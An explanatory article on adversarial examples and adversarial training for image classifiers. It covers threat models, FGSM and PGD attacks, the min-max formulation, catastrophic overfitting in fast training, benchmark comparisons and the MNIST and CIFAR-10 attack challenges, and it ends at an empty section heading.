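# Adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples: how strong it is and what verification shows about it

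## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks harder to fool. In standard training, a network learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "frog" or "truck". In adversarial training, an attack program first alters each example slightly to make the network do badly, and the network then learns the right answer for the altered version. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists it as one of three main classes of defence that have proven resilient. The other two are formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and picks the most common answer.

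It is hard to tell how well adversarial training works, because a failed attack may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. A proof would settle the question, but proofs about neural networks take a lot of computation and are often infeasible for large networks.

### How a classifier works

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a class. Most research on adversarial training uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Both datasets are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use them, partly because attacks, and especially proofs of robustness, take so much computation.

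A network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total z through a simple function. The most popular is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and, within each region, the output is a linear function of the pixels. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit.

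In training, the loss measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changed, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

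Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare attacks with training in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker therefore uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. Each entry shows whether to increase or decrease that pixel's value to raise the loss, and how much a small change would affect it.

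### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the changed version. The limit is needed because an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

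For images, the most common threat model limits how much the attacker can change any single pixel. Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels. Its ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its entries. The attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation limit, so all the pixels can change at once, each by up to ε in either direction.

Papers give ε on two scales, which often causes confusion. Some measure brightness from 0 to 1, and others from 0 to 255 because ordinary image files store 256 levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 0.3 on the first scale for MNIST and ε = 8 on the second for CIFAR-10. On the first scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Both limits are still in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports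 results for them and for the smaller limits of 0.1 and 2/255.

The limit of 0.3 for MNIST is about ten times 0.031, and people can see changes that large, but they can still read the digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that each MNIST pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", so a digit stays readable after a large change in brightness. Mądry and colleagues note that beyond a limit of about 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the digit.

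An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its capability. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and says white-box attacks are worth studying mainly because they show the worst case. White-box attacks are the right test of a defence because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Research on adversarial training mostly assumes a white-box attacker who succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer.

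Resistance to small perturbations of this kind is only part of what people want from a robust classifier. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defences, describes it as necessary but not sufficient.

### The discovery, and the linear explanation

Researchers had found adversarial examples for spam filters by 2004. Work on deep networks followed in 2013, when two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to search for inputs that a classifier would get wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. An exact solution was too hard to compute, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss measured against the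 wrong label. They varied the weight on size to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. This worked for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Adversarial changes cause far more errors than random noise of similar size. On two small MNIST networks, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. The adversarial examples also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, built adversarial examples for the first, and enlarged the changes to size 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with under 3% for random noise of that size. Transfer helps a black-box attacker, who can build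 adversarial examples on their own network and then try them on the target.

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arise from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. The simplest possible classifier is enough to illustrate their argument.

Take a classifier with a single score, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Suppose the score is positive and the attacker wants to push it down. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

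δ = −ε · sign(w), which lowers the score by ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No allowed perturbation shifts the score more, because each pixel already contributes as much as it can. (This ignores the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which restricts the attacker a little.) For example, if every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.001, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image together shift the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784, which is enough to change the class of an image with a score of 0.5. If the attacker instead moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.028, which is 28 times smaller. The worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs, so with the same weights and limit it is about 3.07 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

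For a deep network there is no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient can stand in for one. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the loss as if it were linear around the image and taking one full-sized step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear classifier it finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly; for a deep network it is an approximation, and attacks that take many smaller steps, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), usually do better.

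Even this approximate attack greatly increased error rates. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under FGSM. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced a standard MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

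The success of FGSM made the linear explanation popular, but later evidence has seriously weakened it as an account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's output changes from one linear piece to the next along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. Many tiny changes that all push the same way can still add up to a large one, as the arithmetic above shows, but it is much less clear whether that is the main reason deep networks fail.

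### Two measures of robustness

One way to measure robustness is by robust accuracy at a fixed distance ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as ε-robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of that input. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of inputs for which the classifier is both correct and ε-robust. Both conditions are needed because a network can assign the same wrong class to an image and every input near it. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

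The other measure, minimum adversarial distortion, is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. There is a simple formula for the linear classifier above, but not for deep networks. Dividing the classifier's score of 0.5 by its total weight of 7.84 gives about 0.064, so no smaller change per pixel can flip the answer.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose minimum distortion is greater than ε, counting the minimum distortion as zero for images the network already gets wrong. For example, if five test images have minimum distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.35, robust accuracy is 40% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.3. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε, because which of two networks is more robust can depend on ε. Average minimum distortion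 doesn't require choosing an ε, but a few very robust images can pull the average up. Most published comparisons use robust accuracy at one agreed ε.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

Nobody can find true robust accuracy by trying every perturbation. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole brightness levels, so the number of possible altered images can be about 3,780 digits long. In practice, researchers use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs to find a lower bound.

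A successful attack produces an input that the network gets wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. Gradient-based attacks in particular can get stuck. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, traced some of the worst results of a strong attack to searches that first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled on a more distant one. Accuracy under attack, or empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, a standard MNIST network in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* misclassified 1.1% of unaltered test digits and 70.8% of digits after a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1, so its true robust accuracy at that limit is at most 29.2%.

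A verifier works from the other side. It is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. When it succeeds, the proof covers every perturbation in the threat model, including those that future attacks might find. When it doesn't, the network may have an adversarial example there, or the verifier's method may be too crude to rule one out. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof, is thus a lower bound:

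certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack then breaks 400 of those, and a verifier proves 300 of the rest safe. Empirical robust accuracy is 55% and certified accuracy is 30%. The truth lies somewhere between, and it depends on 250 images that neither the attack nor the verifier could settle. (Terms vary between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the verified share, which is the lower bound.)

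*RobustBench* warns that certified accuracy is often far below true robust accuracy, especially when certification played no part in the training, as with networks that have had only adversarial training. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to verify but may still be easy to fool. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a fragile network or a weak verifier. Even a successful proof applies only to its threat model, so a proof for ε = 8/255 gives no assurance at 9/255 or against an attacker who rotates the picture.

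## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work?

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss, S the set of allowed perturbations, and E the average over images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training, which looks for the weights that make the highest loss, averaged over images, as small as possible. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

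If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below about 0.69, no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer, because the correct class always has more than half of the probability. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Adversarial training instead uses the best perturbation that an attack can find, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

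### The attack and the training loop

The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose is projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image, it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
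5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) FGSM, the one-step attack from the previous section, is what remains if the attacker skips the random start and takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed region in 30 steps on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, so the attack has some steps left to adjust the perturbation.

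An example with a single pixel shows why small steps help. Suppose the loss is −(δ − 0.04)², which peaks at δ = 0.04, and ε is 0.1. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but only the differences matter here.) At δ = 0 the loss is −0.0016 and the gradient is positive, so the attacker should increase δ. One full step goes past the peak to δ = 0.1, where the loss is −0.0036, lower than at the start. With steps of 0.02, PGD goes to 0.02 and then to 0.04, where the loss and its gradient are both 0. With steps of 0.03, however, PGD would miss the peak and jump back and forth between 0.03 and 0.06.

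If the peak is instead at 0.15, outside the allowed region, PGD reaches 0.1 after five steps of 0.02. The gradient is still positive, so the sixth step goes to 0.12, and the projection brings δ back to 0.1, which is the best allowed point. A single step of 0.1 would have reached the same point. One step is enough when the loss rises all the way to the edge of the region, but it can fail badly when the loss starts to fall before the edge.

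Training puts this attack inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed, and move the weights to lower the loss.
5. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

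The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed and old adversarial examples may no longer work. One random start per image is enough, since the image gets a new start each time it comes up. With the CIFAR-10 settings, each update takes seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so PGD training is much slower than standard training.

### Does PGD find the worst case?

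A network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many local maxima, which are points where no small change raises the loss further. PGD can stop at any of them. If a few were much higher than the rest, PGD would usually miss them, and the network would not be trained against the worst perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it 20 times on the same image from different random starts. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps, and ended at similar values each time, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The final losses were again tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This held for both standard and adversarially trained networks, though the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

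The runs ended at different points. The distances between the maxima were close to those expected between random points in the allowed region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. So many different perturbations are about equally bad.

From this, Mądry and colleagues inferred that PGD is a "universal" attack among first-order methods, which use only gradients. They conjectured that no other attack of this kind would find much higher losses, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

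This was a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is limited. Even 100,000 starts cover almost none of a region with 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. The experiments also measured loss, while an attacker wants errors. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the first class is correct. The network classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 0.92. At another allowed point, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the point where the network is right.

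*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) starts from this mismatch. For each wrong class, its attack maximises the gap by which that class's logit exceeds the correct one's, then keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. A positive gap always means an error. The training step still minimises cross-entropy, so the attacker and trainer no longer have exactly opposite goals, which makes the game non-zero-sum. Cevher, a co-author, reports in a lecture of the same title that training with ten steps of the new attack avoided robust overfitting, a gradual fall in robust accuracy on test images as training goes on.

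Later measurements also count against the claim that PGD is a universal attack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tested networks from more than twenty training methods with PGD and with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 54.2% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack. A network trained with LIET, a faster method, kept 56.0% and 50.0%, so PGD ranks the two methods in the wrong order. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that two improved versions of PGD, which also rely on gradients alone, accounted for all of AutoAttack's successes on the networks in that study.

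### Why training can use the gradient at the worst case

Step 4 of the training loop treats the perturbations as fixed while it changes the weights. It isn't obvious that this is allowed, because new weights may have a different worst perturbation. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. If g is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

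∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

In other words, find the worst perturbation, freeze it, and take the ordinary gradient.

For example, let the loss be θ − (δ − θ)², with θ well inside the allowed range for δ. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ, which has a slope of 1. Differentiating the original formula with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives 1 + 2(δ − θ), which is also 1 at δ = θ. The slopes match because, although the worst perturbation moves when θ changes, a small shift in δ near a maximum hardly affects the loss.

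Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions in three ways. The first is that their loss is not smooth, because a ReLU has a corner at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that this is harmless because the corners make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so training will practically never land on one.

PGD also finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues replied that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update at least helps against an attacker confined to that region, though this is weaker than progress against the real worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which a suboptimal attack point produces an update of zero, so training makes no progress. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the view that the theorem does not strictly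 apply but the method works well in practice.

The third assumption is that the worst perturbation is unique. Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for the case where several perturbations are equally bad. According to the corollary, a small step against the gradient at any one of them will lower the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that this is false, because the step can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

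Their counterexample has one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every perturbation is a worst case. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a training step lowers θ, say to −0.1. The worst-case perturbation is then δ = −1, and the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.1.

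In the original proof, the claim that moving against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss is derived from the fact that moving along the gradient raises it. This inference holds for smooth functions but can fail at a corner. For example, |θ| increases in both directions from zero.

The same thing can happen when the weights can still be improved, unlike in this example, where θ = 0 is already the best possible weight. Take two weights, a and b, and two perturbations with losses a + 2b and a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 0. The gradient of the first loss is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it gives a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss falls to −0.5, but the second rises to 0.3, so the worst-case loss increases. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 against that lowers both losses to −0.1.

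Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and searches for the combination of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent direction.

Ties, or at least near-ties, seem to be normal in real networks. Cevher shows that perturbations from different starts stay well apart while their losses cluster around the same value, which matches what Mądry and colleagues saw in 2017. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, but only in networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values using batch averages. In networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation,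 PGD training still did better, although the near-ties might lead one to expect a clear advantage for DDi. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain PGD's better results in these networks.

The counterexample has therefore changed the theory more than the practice. The case for updating on a single PGD example now rests mostly on experiments. When Mądry and colleagues trained this way, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily. However, *AT-Field* (2026) proves that training images in different batches can pull the weights in conflicting directions, so that gradient descent cycles and the training loss may never settle.

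### Robust networks need more capacity

Solving the min-max problem is only useful if the solution has a low loss, which depends on the network. In standard training, the network has to separate individual points, such as images of frogs from images of trucks. Adversarial training also requires it to separate the boxes around those points, because everything within ε of a frog must be classified as a frog. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through the boxes.

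Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks of different sizes. On MNIST, they began with a tiny network whose first two layers had two and four filters, where a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. They then repeatedly doubled the network's size. Small networks learned to classify digits well with standard training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks could learn under PGD training, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as they grew.

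One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider. Under PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. In this case, the added capacity mostly reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and improved robustness much less.

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect what it had learned. Its first layer had 32 filters, but only 3 were in use. Each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it simply multiplied each pixel value x by a constant α. After the constant term and the ReLU, the output is max(0, αx − β), which is zero for any pixel below a threshold and increases with the pixel's value above it.

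This is a sensible defence for MNIST. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero. A white ink pixel can fall no lower than 0.7, so the filter still outputs a positive value there. The first layer therefore removes most of the attacker's changes to the background. This depends on MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white, so it would not carry over to colour photographs.

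The network had also learned to predict some classes less readily than others, perhaps because those classes are easier to attack. But when Mądry and colleagues built the thresholds and this bias into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

### Why one-step training fails

Most of the computation goes into the repeated attack steps. Training on FGSM examples, which need only one step, is faster, but it failed to protect Mądry and colleagues' wide network against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0.0% on PGD examples, even when PGD used only seven steps.

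The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 90.3%, lower than on attacked images, which should not happen with a real defence. FGSM produces a very narrow set of examples and computes them from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label. The network can learn to recognise the attack's pattern instead of learning to resist the attack. This is called label leaking.

The one-pixel example suggests how a network can defeat FGSM without becoming robust. If the loss peaks near the image and falls again before the edge, FGSM's full step lands beyond the peak, where the loss is low. Training on FGSM examples favours any network whose loss has this shape, because it uses only the loss at the edge. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. When ε is small, the loss has less room to curve, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM was then a reasonable attack to train against.

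### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works for a while and then suddenly fails, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. According to *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), Eric Wong and colleagues described the problem and found that a random perturbation before the FGSM step seemed to prevent it. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion then showed that the problem came back at larger perturbation limits. They proposed GradAlign, which penalises the network when the gradients at neighbouring points differ, but this takes a lot of computation. De Jorge and colleagues instead used more random noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a range wider than ε and does not clip the result.

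Pan has made the most detailed record of a collapse. In ordinary FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). Pan repeated the run and saved the weights much more often. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network also kept resisting FGSM, so nothing in the training loop showed the failure. Even testing with a weak three-step PGD attack was misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

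Pan measured the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 if their directions agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine gave a short warning of the collapse, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. The training attack was gradually becoming ineffective. By the end, the network was in effect training on clean images, which would also explain the rise in clean accuracy.

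According to Pan, training doesn't correct this because the training loss barely changes, so gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

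Other recent explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a certain answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. On this view, the one-step perturbation has become the trigger, which fits the 95.1% score on FGSM examples well. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, such as, perhaps, the wheels of cars and trucks. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, because they describe what the network does once the weights have moved to where Pan's account places them. None of the three fully explains why the collapse starts when it does.

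### How well fast adversarial training works now

*SORA* (2026) sorts the proposed fixes by strategy, including random noise, extra penalties in the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training. Comparing them used to be difficult, because researchers tested their methods on different networks with different training schedules. Pan and Yao trained them all on the same network for the same 100 epochs, without extra data, and repeated each run three times. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

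| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard deviation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 0.1 | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 0.2 | 117 min |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 0.2 | 49 min |

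LIET removes information about the label from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% here instead of zero, probably because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, and that version can come from before a collapse.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, which is true of PGD in its original form. But the benchmark gives the fast methods weight averaging, which alone adds six points to PGD with almost no extra computation. It is fairer to compare them with PGD plus weight averaging, in the second row. The best fast methods come within half a point of it in less than half the time, which is still a very good result given that one-step training once produced 0.0%.

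This does not hold for every method on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT falls to 14.4%, while LIET scores 26.6% and PGD with weight averaging scores 26.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder still, LIET scores 19.9% and PGD 19.8%, a difference well within the noise.

Pan's own method also adds penalties that keep the outputs for clean and altered images close together, and it tracks the network's accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average. It equalled PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, scoring 50.5%, and beat it on CIFAR-100 with 27.2% and on Tiny-ImageNet with 20.5%. A CIFAR-10 run took about an hour, compared with two for PGD.

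The reset never happened on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and it happened in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, so most of the gain comes from the penalties. But without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The run that needed it finished at 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.9% with a threshold of 10, because the reset came one epoch too late. The reset also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift there too.

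Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. One run without the reset also collapsed in a way that the check would have missed. It kept its high accuracy under PGD on the held-out images but lost its robustness on the test images.

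## Did the defence survive stronger attacks?

Stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy originally reported for PGD training by only about one to three percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Similar attacks removed most or all of the apparent robustness of many rival defences. However, an early claim that the PGD-trained MNIST network also resists changes measured by the ℓ2 norm was wrong.

### The original results

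Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with several attacks at ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. With restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random starting points and succeeds if any run fools the network. The same network's measured accuracy therefore fell by about four points when the attacker did 50 times as much computation.

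On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the wide network from the previous section scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD attack used in its training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version. A standard network of the same size scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under the 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 network's robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". They also tried PGD with a different loss, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. This attack left 94.0% accuracy on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, so it was no stronger than their best cross-entropy attack.

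They then tested transfer attacks by generating adversarial examples on a second copy of each dataset's robust network, trained from different random weights. Accuracy stayed above 95% on MNIST and fell to 64.2% on CIFAR-10, still well above the 45.8% under direct attack.

The attack's success depended heavily on which network was used to build the adversarial examples. PGD examples built on a standard wide CIFAR-10 network cut another standard copy's accuracy to 0.0%, but the adversarially trained network still classified 86.0% of them correctly, barely below its accuracy on clean images. An attacker who can't see a robust network's weights therefore does much better by training a robust copy and building the examples on that.

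### The public challenges

Researchers who test their own defence may miss its weaknesses, so Mądry's group invited others to attack theirs. In *MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the group released the architecture and training code of a robust network but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them. They released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard, for white-box attacks, in November. They also ran a parallel contest for CIFAR-10, *CIFAR10 Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

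The strongest CIFAR-10 attack in the table below comes from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). The starting figures are from the organisers' own best attacks.

| Challenge | Accuracy at the start | Lowest accuracy later | Date of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box | 96.08% | 92.76% | September 2017 |
| MNIST, white-box | 89.62% | 88.00% | August 2021 |
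| CIFAR-10, black-box | 63.39% | no better entry | – |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 47.04% | 44.03% | August 2019 |

Nearly four years of white-box attacks on the MNIST network lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points. The seven best attacks all left it between 88.00% and 88.36%, although they search in different ways and one doesn't use gradients. This agreement suggests that more attacks of this kind would lower the accuracy little further, but it doesn't prove it, and exact verifiers have found adversarial examples that PGD misses.

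Much of the improvement in the attacks came from tuning PGD. Gowal and colleagues reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD by tuning the attack's step size, loss and optimiser. Their own attack, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in a separate run instead of targeting whichever wrong class is currently closest.

A one-dimensional example shows why MultiTargeted helps. Suppose an attacker can move an input left or right. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to change the prediction, while moving far enough left changes the prediction to class 2. A PGD run that starts on the right may keep raising the class 1 score until it gets stuck at the edge of the allowed region. One of MultiTargeted's runs aims only at class 2, so it moves left from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues tested both attacks on a million random linear classifiers with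 three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always found one.

### Masked and obfuscated gradients

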